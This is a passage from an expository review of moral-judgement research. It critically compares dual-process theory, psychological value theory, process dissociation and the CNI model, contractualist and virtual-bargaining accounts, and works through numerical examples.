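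Quinlan and Cohen doubt that the evidence from these patients supports the theory either. Koenigs and colleagues studied only six people with ventromedial damage, and the damage affected an area that Greene and colleagues had linked to utilitarian judgement. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza argued that the patients should therefore have become less utilitarian. Greene replied that the damage had weakened the emotional response, which left no conflict to overcome, and that the patients could still do the utilitarian reasoning using a different area. He may be right, but he proposed these separate roles for the two areas after seeing the result.

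Even if the patient findings are entirely reliable, they do not show that two processes produce separate verdicts that then compete. In the earlier example of Crockett's sum, pushing the man had a model-based value of 4 and the other systems contributed −4.8, giving a total of −0.8 and a 31% chance of pushing. If damage removes the −4.8, the chance rises to 98%. If it removes the 4 instead, the chance falls below 1%. Damage in two places can therefore have opposite effects even when a single calculation determines the decision. The findings support Greene's view that moral judgement has separate sources, but they do not show how those sources are combined.

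### One process that compares values

The psychologists Dale Cohen and Philip Quinlan argue that a single process is enough. Their psychological value theory treats a moral dilemma as an ordinary choice in which people try to save whoever has the higher "psychological value", meaning importance, worth or usefulness to the person deciding. *Psychological Value Theory* (Cohen, Campbell and Quinlan, 2023) applies the theory to charitable donations.

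To measure these values, Cohen and colleagues told participants that a chimpanzee was worth 1,000 points and asked them to rate other things in proportion, so something twice as valuable should get 2,000. The ratings for a nun, a thief or an astronaut vary from person to person, so each has a distribution of values. The researchers assume that this distribution also describes how one person's perception of the value fluctuates from moment to moment.

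The theory then uses a sequential sampling model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. Suppose one person will die unless the participant acts, and acting will kill a bystander instead. At each moment, the model draws a value *v* at random from each person's distribution and applies this rule:

- If v(condemned) − v(bystander) > c, take a step towards acting.
- Otherwise, take a step towards doing nothing.

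The criterion *c* is 0 for an unbiased person. The person decides when the steps towards one answer outnumber the steps towards the other by a set amount, *b*. (The full model adds noise and gives recent samples more weight.) When the two distributions barely overlap, nearly all the steps go the same way, so the choice is quick and consistent. More overlap makes the steps change direction more often, so the choice becomes slower and less predictable.

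A bias towards inaction can take two forms. With a *starting bias*, the walk begins closer to the threshold for doing nothing. With an *evaluation bias*, *c* is above 0, so the condemned person's value has to exceed the bystander's by some margin before the difference counts in favour of acting. Cohen and Quinlan compare the first to giving one runner a head start and the second to giving one runner faster shoes.

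If *b* is 5, a simplified version of the walk gives the following results:

| Chance that each step is towards acting | Acts, unbiased start | Average number of steps, unbiased start | Acts, starting two steps closer to inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 19 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 8 | 98% |

In this simple version, with an unbiased start, the two answers to any one dilemma take the same time on average. That time depends on how close the options are. The theory is therefore consistent with Greene's concession, and it can explain why people refuse to kill the boss more quickly than they decide what to do about the baby.

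### How well the theory fits

Quinlan and Cohen state that the theory accounts for over 90% of the variance in people's choices and response times. The published fits most relevant to trolley problems are close to that figure or slightly below it. These fits are to average choices and response times for groups of similar trials. The theory does not predict what a particular person will do on a given occasion.

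Impressively, the values used in these fits come from people who did not make the moral choices. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* (Cohen, Quinlan and Liu, 2023) used American students' ratings to predict the choices of British and Chinese students, with fits of 0.88 to 0.93. With most sequential sampling models, researchers instead estimate the values from the choices they are trying to explain.

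However, the bias is not measured independently in this way, and it sometimes accounts for most of the variance the model explains. For the Chinese students, the model explained only 32% of the variance without a starting bias and 93% with one. The starting point was 57% of the way from the middle to the threshold for doing nothing, compared with 10% in the British experiment with single individuals.

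Cohen and Quinlan (2025) investigated the cause of the bias in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*. Each dilemma involved two of 23 kinds of people, one about to die and the other safe. The dilemmas varied in whether the participant or someone else would have to do the killing, and in whether the method was strangling or left unspecified. The person about to die had the higher value in about half the trials, so an unbiased participant would act about half the time.

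In the second experiment, the condemned person faced several days of torture before death. The third kept the torture but replaced strangling with a humane lethal injection. Cohen and Quinlan expected both changes to reduce the bias, because the torture makes it worse to abandon a valuable person, and the injection makes it less bad to kill one by mistake.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Chose to act | General bias towards inaction (standard deviations) | Fit (r²) |
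|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary death | 74 | 38% | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Torture | 62 | 44% | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Torture, with lethal injection in some trials | 86 | 48% | 0.13 | 0.88 |

The bias fell as predicted, and in the injection trials a shift of 0.11 in the other direction almost cancelled it. An evaluation bias fitted the first experiment better than a starting bias did. This raises a question about the earlier study of British and Chinese students, which considered only a starting bias.

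Other researchers have used sequential sampling to separate bias from caution. In *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources* (2022), Andrejević, White and colleagues asked 122 people to judge how others had shared something. Participants who expected to learn more about the recipient set their thresholds further apart, so they waited for more evidence. Judging a bad action instead changed the bias and the rate at which evidence accumulated. A slow moral judgement can therefore come from caution rather than conflict.

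### Does bias explain the refusal to push?

Psychological value theory attributes the lower rate of sacrifice in Footbridge to a stronger bias towards inaction. None of Cohen and Quinlan's three experiments used Footbridge, and the closest comparison did not reproduce the effect. In the first two experiments, people were no less willing to act when acting meant strangling someone, which requires muscular force. This is also a difficulty for Greene, who treats personal force as the trigger for the emotional response. But participants in the first experiment judged an average of 186 very short dilemmas in 40 minutes, and may have stopped imagining what strangling someone would be like.

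A starting bias alone may also be too weak to produce a majority of refusals. Cohen and Quinlan note that biases matter less when the options differ greatly in value, and most people presumably value five strangers well above one. In the simplified walk, suppose 80% of the steps are towards pushing. Even if the walk starts one step away from refusal, the person still pushes 75% of the time.

An evaluation bias can, but only if *c* is larger than the typical difference in value between the five and the one. *c* then has the same effect as the finite penalty for intentional killing that a programmer could add to ACORDA. Calling *c* a bias suggests a tendency to make mistakes, but a deontologist could use the same equation and would call *c* the strength of the duty not to kill.

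Cohen and Quinlan reply that the bias must come from consequentialist reasoning because it responds to costs. But a person who weighs a duty not to kill against a duty to prevent suffering would also be more willing to act when the alternative is torture, and only an absolute duty would be unaffected. Cohen and Quinlan also acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish an evaluation bias from a change in values. They prefer the first interpretation because costs change biases in other kinds of decision, but people may see more value in saving someone from torture and death than from death alone.

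Bias can explain the refusal only if its size can be predicted from something other than the refusal itself. The torture experiments are a reasonable start, because Cohen and Quinlan predicted the direction of the change in advance. The contrast between pushing the man and dropping him through a trapdoor would be a harder test. He dies the same way under the same trolley in both cases, so his suffering cannot explain why nearly twice as many people approved of the trapdoor in Greene's 2009 study. If Cohen and Quinlan also count the bystander's own distress at pushing someone against the act, they bring back the aversion that Greene's theory describes.

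So far, the bias mostly redescribes the refusal to push, though the theory does explain how the same decision process could produce both answers and why some dilemmas take longer than others. Its experiments also measure what people say they *would* do, not what they judge permissible. A person might think it permissible to save an astronaut rather than a thief but be unwilling to do it, or might save the astronaut while believing that the two have an equal right to life.

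### Compromises between soldiers and civilians

In all these dilemmas, people can only accept or refuse the whole sacrifice. In a 2022 experiment by Ricardo Guzmán, Leda Cosmides and colleagues, participants repeatedly faced a trolley-like dilemma about a war, in which sacrificing civilians would save soldiers. They could sacrifice none, some or all of the civilians, and the number of soldiers saved per civilian varied between rounds.

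Guzmán and colleagues proposed that people have a "moral trade-off system" that ranks every combination of civilians and soldiers saved according to how right each seems, then selects the highest-ranked one available. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) report in *Reply to Greene* that most people made many compromise judgements.

If one fixed ranking lies behind all of a person's choices, those choices should be consistent. Guzmán and colleagues tested this with the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a standard from economics. Suppose, for illustration, that someone faces two situations:

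- Four civilians are at risk, and each one sacrificed saves two soldiers. The person sacrifices one, so three civilians and two soldiers live.
- Six civilians are at risk, and each one sacrificed saves one soldier. The person sacrifices five, so one civilian and five soldiers live.

In the first situation, the person saved three civilians and two soldiers when they could have saved one civilian and six soldiers. Since one and six is better than one and five, the choice implies that they rank three and two above one and five. In the second, they saved one civilian and five soldiers when they could have saved three of each. Since three and three is better than three and two, this choice implies that they rank one and five above three and two. No single ranking fits both choices, so the choices violate GARP.

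A person who multiplied the number of civilians saved by the number of soldiers saved, and chose the option with the highest product, would be consistent. That rule selects two civilians and four soldiers in the first situation, and three of each in the second. The participants who made compromises had a median of zero GARP violations.

Many simple models cannot produce compromises. If every civilian's life has one fixed weight and every soldier's life another, the best option is to save all of one group, except when the two exactly balance. Adding a fixed penalty for each killing gives the same result. A weighted model can favour a compromise only if each further civilian death matters more than the last, or each further soldier saved matters less. A race between a process that forbids killing civilians and one that minimises deaths would also produce only extreme answers.

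Greene replied in a letter that dual-process theory does not deny that people can compromise. He cited his and Amitai Shenhav's proposal that the brain integrates emotional responses with utilitarian assessments, and said the theory allows people to respond to changing costs and benefits. Cosmides and colleagues answered that his reply missed their main point, because responding to incentives does not by itself make a series of choices consistent. In their analysis, responding to incentives led to many violations of GARP. They added that the alarm bell in Greene's earlier account should prevent compromises, and that the integration version does not specify how many civilians a person would sacrifice.

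They are right that Greene's theory did not predict the result, but they overstate their case when they claim that no version of it could. Suppose one process favours saving all the civilians, the other favours saving all the soldiers, and the person always settles halfway between them. In the two situations above, that person would make the same consistent choices as the one who multiplied. In situations of this form, a person who always sacrifices the same share of the civilians never violates GARP, even without ranking the options or searching for the best one.

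If someone's choices pass GARP, a fixed ranking could have produced them, but the person may not have such a ranking in mind. The halfway rule would not describe anyone who sacrifices a larger share of the civilians when each death saves more soldiers. Evidence about how that share changes would therefore help more in choosing between the theories than the number of GARP violations.

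## Estimating the two tendencies separately

Someone who refuses to push the man in Footbridge may be strongly averse to killing, care little about the five, or dislike intervening in anything. One answer cannot distinguish these possibilities, and neither can answers to more dilemmas of the same kind, because in all of them the action that saves more lives also breaks a rule. Approvals are just as ambiguous. People high in psychopathy approve of such sacrifices more often than others do, but probably not because they care more about the people saved.

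### Process dissociation

*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) adapted process dissociation, a method from memory research. The method compares cases where the two tendencies conflict with cases where they agree. In a conflict dilemma, a harmful act does more good than harm, as in the case of the crying baby and the soldiers. In an agreement dilemma, the act does more harm than good. For example, if the soldiers only wanted to steal food, smothering the baby would break a rule against killing and also have worse results.

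The method assumes that the utilitarian tendency determines the answer with probability U. If it does not, the deontological tendency determines the answer with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. The rejection rates are therefore:

P(reject | agreement) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject | conflict) = (1 − U) × D

Solving these for the two unknowns gives:

U = P(reject | agreement) − P(reject | conflict)

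D = P(reject | conflict) / (1 − U)

A person who rejects the harm in 90% of agreement dilemmas and 60% of conflict dilemmas has a U of 0.30 and a D of 0.60/0.70 = 0.86. A second person who also rejects it in 60% of conflict dilemmas, but in only 65% of agreement dilemmas, has a U of 0.05 and a D of 0.63. Conflict dilemmas alone would give both people the same score, although the second person's judgements hardly depend on whether the harm does any good.

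Conway and Gawronski found that cognitive load lowered U without affecting D, and that a manipulation designed to increase empathy raised D without affecting U. People with more empathic concern had a higher D, and people who enjoy effortful thinking tended to have a higher U. Patil et al. (2021) linked U, but not D, to performance on a test of cognitive reflection. Dual-process theory predicts this pattern, which is more informative than a drop in approvals of sacrifice under load because a change in either tendency could cause that drop.

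### Adding a preference for inaction

In these dilemmas, rejecting the harm always means doing nothing, so a person who dislikes intervening gets a high D whatever they think about killing. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds cases in which a moral norm requires action. Its CNI model estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

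Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, give an example about a hospital director and a foreign student with a contagious virus. The story has four versions:

| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting: a medicine would stop the virus spreading but kill the student | The virus kills elderly people and children | The virus causes stomach cramps |
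| A norm requires acting: the student will die unless she leaves quarantine for treatment at home | The virus causes stomach cramps | The virus kills elderly people and children |

The model is a decision tree with three branching points:

1. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences: act if acting does more good than harm, and otherwise do nothing.
2. If it does not follow the consequences, then with probability N it follows the norm: do nothing if the norm forbids acting, and act if the norm requires it.
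3. If it follows neither, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

Adding up the branches that end in action gives four equations. *R* is the share of answers that reach the last branch and end in action, (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The percentages use estimates from *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction*, a study of 139 Chinese adults, in which C was 0.120, N 0.249 and I 0.451.

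| Norm | Acting does more | Probability of acting | With these estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids acting | Good | C + R | 48% |
| Forbids acting | Harm | R | 36% |
| Requires acting | Good | C + (1 − C)N + R | 70% |
| Requires acting | Harm | (1 − C)N + R | 58% |

Process dissociation has two equations and two unknowns, so it can fit almost any pair of rejection rates perfectly. The CNI model has four equations and three unknowns, so it can fail to fit the data. The model requires consequences to make the same difference under both kinds of norm, which here is 12 percentage points. Gawronski and Ng report that it has fitted adequately in most studies.

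The dilemmas used in process dissociation correspond to the first two rows, and substituting the equations in those rows into its formulas gives U = C and D = N + (1 − N) × I. For the Chinese sample, D would be 0.59, more than twice N, because it also includes inaction unrelated to norms.

### What the separation changes

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants and combined the results where enough studies had examined the same question. Some of the average correlations were:

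| | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher psychopathy | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.16 |
| More cognitive reflection | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Deciding what to do, rather than judging what is acceptable | 0.01 | −0.15 | 0.22 |
| Women, compared with men | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The result for psychopathy is the best argument for estimating the two tendencies separately. People high in psychopathy approve of sacrifices mainly because they are less sensitive to norms. If anything, they are also less sensitive to consequences, so it is wrong to call them more utilitarian.

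The third row shows that people follow norms less and avoid action more when they say what they *would* do than when they say what is acceptable. In ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, these two differences have opposite effects and can cancel out, so a researcher modelling permissibility could wrongly conclude that the wording of the question makes no difference.

The evidence on deliberation is less favourable to dual-process theory. Reflection is associated with slightly greater sensitivity to both norms and consequences. Two CNI experiments found that cognitive load raised I and left C and N unchanged, which conflicts with the earlier finding that load lowers U. The added parameter, I, cannot explain this conflict, because if U equals C, a rise in I should increase D and leave U unchanged. However, a German study found that time pressure reduced C, so the evidence is mixed, as is the response-time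 evidence.

The test measures C and N more reliably than I. Among American participants who took it twice, a month apart, scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N but only 0.41 for I. When a variable shows no correlation with I, the reason may therefore be only that the test measured I poorly.

### When people make mistakes

Quinlan and Cohen argue that both methods depend on assumptions they cannot test:

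- Exclusivity: only the listed processes produce answers. Process dissociation lists two and the CNI model three.
- Prescription: each process dictates one particular answer to each dilemma.
- Infallibility: a process that engages never makes a mistake.

Infallibility has the most direct effect on the numbers. Suppose the utilitarian process still engages 30% of the time but now chooses the wrong option in one case out of five. The person with rejection rates of 90% and 60% then gets different scores, as does a second person who starts with a lower D:

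| | Rejects, agreement | Rejects, conflict | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, no errors | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| First person, with errors | 84% | 66% | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Second person, no errors | 65% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Second person, with errors | 59% | 41% | 0.18 | 0.50 |

U falls by 0.12 for both people, although neither has become less inclined to think about consequences. For the second person, U falls while D stays the same, as Conway and Gawronski found under cognitive load. Their result could therefore mean that distracted people engage in utilitarian reasoning less often, or that they do it as often but badly.

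Errors can also make process dissociation detect a tendency that isn't there. Someone who cares only about consequences but picks the wrong option 20% of the time would reject the harm in 80% of agreement dilemmas and 20% of conflict dilemmas. That gives a U of 0.60 and a D of 0.50, which is a substantial deontological score for someone with no deontological inclination.

The CNI model describes this person more accurately than Quinlan and Cohen's criticism suggests. It estimates C at 0.60, N at 0 and I at 0.50. It treats the person's mistakes as coin tosses in its last branch, so they do not produce a false sensitivity to norms. C still understates how often the person reasons about consequences, so the criticism holds for that parameter. In the Chinese sample, about two thirds of answers reached the last branch, where the choice was close to a coin toss. The model cannot determine how many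 of those answers came from mistakes, inattention or some other kind of moral thinking.

Gawronski and Ng wrote before this critique appeared, but their answer to earlier critics applies to it. They say that the parameters describe patterns of answers and imply nothing about the mental processes behind them. If C measures only how closely answers follow the stated consequences, using it does not require assuming that any process is infallible, because mistakes are one possible reason for a weak pattern. This is a good defence of the CNI model as a description, but it also means that a change in C or N cannot, without further evidence, show that a process has become stronger or weaker.

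### Whose norms and consequences?

The prescriptive assumption fails if participants and researchers disagree about what a norm requires or which outcome is better. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, asked participants about both and concluded that such disagreements could largely explain the CNI results. In one dilemma, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless someone approves a ransom, which the guerrillas will spend on weapons. The CNI researchers apparently assumed that a norm requires paying, but a participant may know of no such norm.

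Disagreement of this kind would help to explain some otherwise peculiar answers. The estimates from the Chinese sample imply that people act 36% of the time when both the norm and the consequences count against acting. In the hospital story, that would mean killing the student to spare other people stomach cramps. Baron and Goodwin call answers that go against both considerations "perverse". Gawronski and Ng object to the word, but they acknowledge that the model cannot estimate I reliably without such answers, because only those reveal a preference for acting or not acting as such.

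Supporters again respond to the charge about norms by saying that the model measures whether answers fit a pattern, whatever participants think the norms are. They also checked each scenario separately and found that answers changed as intended in all but the ransom dilemma, which they recommend dropping. That answers the worry that participants ignore the manipulations, but it doesn't show that their reasons match the labels. For example, a surgeon who refuses to kill a patient for organs may be thinking about what would happen to public trust in hospitals, which is a consequence, and the model would still count the refusal towards N.

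A deeper disagreement is over whether a bias against harmful action is part of deontological thinking. Baron and Goodwin think it is, because "first, do no harm" is a deontological rule that favours doing nothing. They add that the duty not to kill is much stronger than the duty to stop someone else from killing, so reversing a dilemma changes the strength of the norm as well as whether it favours action or inaction.

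A small calculation shows how this affects I. Suppose a person ignores consequences, follows norms that forbid action 60% of the time and norms that require action 20% of the time, and otherwise tosses a coin. This person acts in 20% of dilemmas where the norm forbids action and 60% of those where it requires action. The CNI model fits these rates perfectly with an N of 0.40 and an I of 0.67, although the person has no general preference for inaction. Gawronski and Ng say that I is supposed to capture this asymmetry between the two kinds of norm. If so, I includes part of deontological judgement as well as any general preference for inaction, although the model treats the two as separate.

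Researchers have developed several later versions of the model:

- The proCNI model uses only norms that forbid action, and estimates reluctance to change whatever is already happening. If the default is that the harmful act goes ahead, this reluctance favours letting it happen.
- The CNIS model lets participants skip dilemmas, which makes it possible to estimate separate values of N for the two kinds of norm. It found that norms requiring action had the *stronger* effect. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the skip option distorted the answers, since 74% of skips came from dilemmas where norms and consequences conflict.
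- The CAN algorithm drops the tree. It calculates C as the difference that consequences make to the rate of acting, N as the difference that norms make, and A as the overall rate of acting. It usually gives equivalent results, but its scores often correlate with one another, so researchers have to control for the other two when testing each one.

None of these versions includes the distinction between means and side effects. N measures whether people avoid causing immediate harm and act to prevent it, so someone with a high N may accept double effect, reject it or never have considered it.

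### Do the labels fit?

Many of the standard dilemmas do not set a utilitarian answer against a deontological one. Quinlan and Cohen describe a study in which Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel gave five professional philosophers dilemmas adapted from Greene's early experiments. The philosophers found such a conflict in only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones.

Accepting the sacrifice does not show that a person is a utilitarian, even when the dilemma involves a real conflict. Kahane points out that people who accept pushing the man almost always call it permissible rather than required when researchers offer both options. Greene's experiments asked whether an action was "appropriate", which does not clearly distinguish the two. Kahane also predicts that very few people would push the man to save only two others, or to make a larger number of people happier rather than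 save their lives, though utilitarianism can require pushing him in both cases.

Kahane and colleagues later developed a questionnaire that separately measures two parts of utilitarian thinking, willingness to harm some people for the sake of others and impartial concern for everyone's welfare. In their data, approval of sacrifices correlated with willingness to harm but not reliably with impartial concern. Gawronski and Ng combined six CNI studies and found that neither part had a significant positive correlation with C. Willingness to harm had a correlation of −0.44 with N.

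They use these results against Kahane, partly because impartial concern had a small negative correlation with I (−0.14) and so did matter for people's answers. But impartial concern had no link with C, which supports his main complaint. People who profess impartial concern may fail to act on it, as Gawronski and Ng suggest, or C may measure something much narrower than impartial concern, such as attention to the numbers in a story.

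Researchers can also build an untested interpretation into the labels they give to responses. In a 2018 experiment by Bostyn and colleagues, participants could press a button to divert an electric shock from five mice to one. Of those who faced what they took to be real mice and a real shock machine, 16% left the five to be shocked, compared with 34% of those who read about the same choice. The researchers described this as a difference in how often people made consequentialist decisions. Quinlan and Cohen reply that if the options are called A and B, the result is only that people choose A more often in the real situation. A shift in response bias within a single decision process could explain this equally well.

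### Patterns of answers and how they arise

The data do not support any particular order for the branches of the CNI tree, although *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024) interprets them as a sequence of thoughts in which people consider consequences first, then norms, and then fall back on a preference for action or inaction. If N comes before C in the tree, the Chinese sample's four rates of acting give a C of 0.15 and an N of 0.22 instead of 0.12 and 0.25, and the fit is identical. Reanalysing the original CNI experiments with the order reversed left their conclusions unchanged, so the findings do not depend on the order of the branches and are not evidence about the order of thought.

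A person might likewise have a high N because they consciously apply a rule, or because they have simply learned to classify some acts as wrong. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, propose that repetition makes such classifications skilled and automatic, so that they only appear to follow a principle. Someone who had learned in this way that killing is wrong and rescuing is right would give the same answers as a person reasoning from duties.

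Gawronski and Ng argue that an emotional reaction against causing harm should make people avoid action in general and so raise I, but cannot explain why people with a high N act when a norm requires it. This is persuasive if the emotion is an aversion to performing harmful acts, such as the one people felt when firing a fake gun. But concern for the victim gives a person a reason both to refuse to kill the student and to send her home for treatment. In four studies, people with more empathic concern had a higher N, with no reliable difference in C or I. Emotion could therefore produce sensitivity to norms. Testing this would require changing how people feel about the victim while holding constant how they feel about the act.

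## Permissibility as agreement, and the cost of working it out

The CNI model measures how far people's answers follow norms and consequences. It has no parameter for whether the people affected could accept what someone does to them, which decides permissibility according to contractualism. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, an action is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People judge a principle by comparing the burden it would place on them with the burdens others would bear without it. Suppose a principle allowed drivers to block a neighbour's drive whenever this saved them a short walk. The neighbour could reasonably reject it, because being unable to get to work is worse than walking a hundred metres.

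In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues distinguish Scanlon's view from contractarianism, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes and treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people. They use "contractualism" for both views. The two give different answers when one side is in a weak bargaining position. A starving worker may accept terrible terms because the alternative is worse, yet could reasonably reject a principle that let employers impose them. Most computational models of agreement calculate bargains, which requires knowing only people's preferences and what they would get without a deal. Scanlon's test also requires a judgement about which objections are reasonable.

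### Principles with exceptions

Saptawijaya and Pereira translate Scanlon's view into general principles that admit exceptions. In outline, their approach amounts to a rule like this:

```
impermissible ← breaks_principle, not exception
```

The rule is defeasible, so new information can reverse a verdict. In a foggy version of Loop, for example, the agent offers triple effect as a justified exception to double effect once the fog clears. In the story of the robot and the princess, the princess's ban on killing the ninja counts as an exception to the robot's utilitarian rule.

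The model captures how an exception defeats a rule, but the programmer or the princess decides which exceptions to allow, whereas contractualism is meant to provide a way to determine which are justified. The model doesn't test whether the ninja could reasonably reject the utilitarian rule. Double effect is also an odd choice of general principle for a model of Scanlon's theory, since he argued in 2008 that an agent's intentions do not in themselves make an action impermissible.

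Saptawijaya and Pereira's other example is a trial. A man on a footbridge has died on the track below, and witnesses saw the accused on the bridge, but nobody saw a push. The jury has to decide whether the accused pushed him intentionally, which would violate the doctrine of double effect. The probability of this depends on whether the accused was running across the bridge in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery. The program returns "guilty" only if the probability is at least 0.95, which represents proof beyond reasonable doubt.

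Suppose, for illustration, that the probability starts at 0.96, which is odds of 24 to 1. The evidence then arrives in two steps:

1. A witness reports that the accused was running. If this is three times as likely after an accident as after an intentional push, the odds fall to 8 to 1 and the probability to 0.89. The verdict changes to "not guilty".
2. A weather record shows that the bridge was dry. If this is three times as likely after an intentional push as after an accident, the odds return to 24 to 1. The verdict changes back to "guilty".

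Saptawijaya and Pereira describe this as argumentation in line with Scanlon, with the 0.95 standard as common ground. But the evidence concerns only what happened. Both sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the dead man could reasonably have rejected a principle permitting the push. "Not guilty" does not mean "permissible" either, because if the accused slipped, they made no decision to push that needed justifying.

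In this example, a contractualist would ask whether 0.95 is the right standard for conviction. At that level, up to one in twenty of the people convicted could be innocent. A higher standard would protect innocent defendants but free more killers, so defendants and future victims could each object to the standard the other prefers. The program takes 0.95 as given, so it doesn't answer either objection. Many justifications involve changing someone's mind about the facts, but justifying a rule to a person means answering that person's objection to it.

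### Cutting in line

People often accept exceptions to rules that they normally follow. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, investigated this with a rule that everyone knows, "no cutting in line". They recruited 407 people online and kept the data of 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and answered yes or no to whether it was acceptable to cut in for various reasons. There were 25 reasons in all. Acceptance at the deli varied widely:

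| Reason for cutting in | Accepted by about |
|---|---|
| A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| A customer eating soup has dropped his spoon | 85% |
| A customer eating lunch wants more tap water | 56% |
| A customer has just fasted for 24 hours and is extremely hungry | 31% |
| A customer has questions about a catering order for next week | 31% |
| A customer wants to order a sandwich | 21% |

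A slightly more complicated rule, such as "no cutting in if you want what the line is for", does not fit these answers. Most people let the diabetic customer cut in even though he wants to buy something, and make the catering customer wait even though he is not buying anything yet.

Participants also rated how much better or worse off cutting in would make the line as a whole, its first, middle and last members, and the person cutting in. They also judged what would happen to customers if everyone in the same situation cut in, which is the universalisation test that Levine and colleagues had studied with fishermen. Of all these ratings, the universalisation answer correlated most strongly with the verdict. Half the participants gave their ratings before their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no significant difference for any of the 25 reasons.

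In Awad and colleagues' model, the place can affect the verdict directly, as a quick rule would, or the details of the case can affect it through the ratings. For each rating, their simpler version looks up what most people who gave a similar rating said about the same reason for cutting in line. It then takes the most common of these answers as its verdict and uses the place to break ties.

This version correctly predicted 78.7% of the answers held back from training. Awad and colleagues say that it predicts better than standard machine learning. It did beat a random forest (76.5%) and a support vector machine (71.2%), but XGBoost, another standard method, also scored 78.7%. Going by the published acceptance rates, a program that ignored the ratings and always gave the majority's answer for each reason would be right about 72% of the time. The ratings therefore add a useful gain of about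 seven percentage points, but most of the model's accuracy comes from the reason for cutting in.

The study gives stronger evidence that people look beyond the rule than that they look for an agreement. Awad and colleagues treat universalisation as a stand-in for what everyone would agree to, but they asked participants only how well off customers would be, which could matter to a utilitarian too. Participants' ratings of the benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect on their verdicts. This is awkward for any account based on bargaining, because a deal should depend on what both sides gain. The contrast between the diabetic and the sandwich buyer suggests that need matters, but participants who agreed about the reason and disagreed about the size of the benefit did not judge differently.

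### Bargaining in the head

Virtual bargaining makes the role of agreement explicit. On this theory, people decide what to do by imagining what the parties would settle on if they could talk. Take a game in which two players each choose A or B without communicating. If both choose A, they get 10 and 9. If both choose B, they get 1 and 11, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. The first player would never agree to B, and both can work this out, so both choose A. (Option A also has the larger total, 19 against 12, so this game alone cannot distinguish bargaining from maximising the sum.)

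*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to moral rules. In the paper's story, a rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as paint the front door blue or demolish the house. A rule about property forbids this. According to the theory, Hank may break the rule if he and the neighbour would have agreed to it, with Hank giving the neighbour a share of the money.

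A bargain with numbers shows how the prediction works. Suppose the stranger offers $1,000 for a blue door and the neighbour would put up with one for $200. A standard solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. If Hank pays the neighbour *x*, the product is:

(1,000 − x) × (x − 200)

| Payment | Hank's gain | Neighbour's gain | Product |
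|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $800 | $0 | 0 |
| $500 | $500 | $300 | 150,000 |
| $600 | $400 | $400 | 160,000 |
| $1,000 | $0 | $800 | 0 |

The best payment is $600. If the stranger offered only $100, no payment could satisfy both sides, so painting the door would be impermissible. A simple utilitarian calculation would also permit painting for $1,000 and forbid it for $100, but its verdict would be the same whether or not Hank shared the money.

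In the first study, 360 people each judged ten kinds of damage for one size of offer, and a separate group of 100 estimated how much compensation an owner would demand for each kind. Acceptance rose with the offer and fell with the compensation demanded, as the theory predicts. When asked how much Hank owed the neighbour, many participants chose half the offer, while others seem to have chosen enough to compensate for the damage. Levine and colleagues had predicted both answers, because the neighbour might settle for compensation or hold out for an even split.

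That flexibility makes the prediction less likely to fail than it looks. In the blue door example, Nash's solution is $600, while half the offer is $500 and compensation is $200. For an offer of a million dollars, Nash's solution is $500,100, practically an even split. The study therefore shows that people care about both the damage and the offer, but it doesn't show how they calculate a bargain.

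A second study tested whether people were trying to do the most good. Hank is now offered a million dollars to paint the house of Steve, a stranger he cannot contact, and reads about Carol, whose house somebody else repainted by mistake. Of 163 participants, 42% thought Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and nobody thought he should pay only Carol. Fewer than 2% wanted him to accept the offer and give the money to charity, although that would probably do the most good. These results count against the explanations that people were maximising welfare or were generally concerned for anyone whose house had been repainted. They fit virtual bargaining, but they also fit the ordinary rule that people should pay for the damage they cause.

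In the same study, another 42% wanted Hank to turn the stranger away. In the first study, almost 60% rejected every case they saw. Levine and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been following a strict rule, or may have imagined a bargain but given great weight to keeping rules or expected the neighbour to be furious. Most people in a different group, who read that the stranger would kill Hank's son unless Hank damaged the property, accepted breaking the rule. Many of those who refused the money would therefore presumably have made an exception in an emergency. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether they would also make one if they knew that the neighbour would be happy with the deal, but did not run this test.

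### A reasonable neighbour

The last studies varied the neighbour's character. Some participants read that he was very reasonable and would probably agree to have his house painted if it left him better off. Others read that he was very unreasonable, "incredibly protective of his house", and would probably refuse. A first attempt with 145 people was inconclusive. When Levine and colleagues added another 582, participants were clearly more likely to want Hank to accept and share the money if the neighbour was reasonable.

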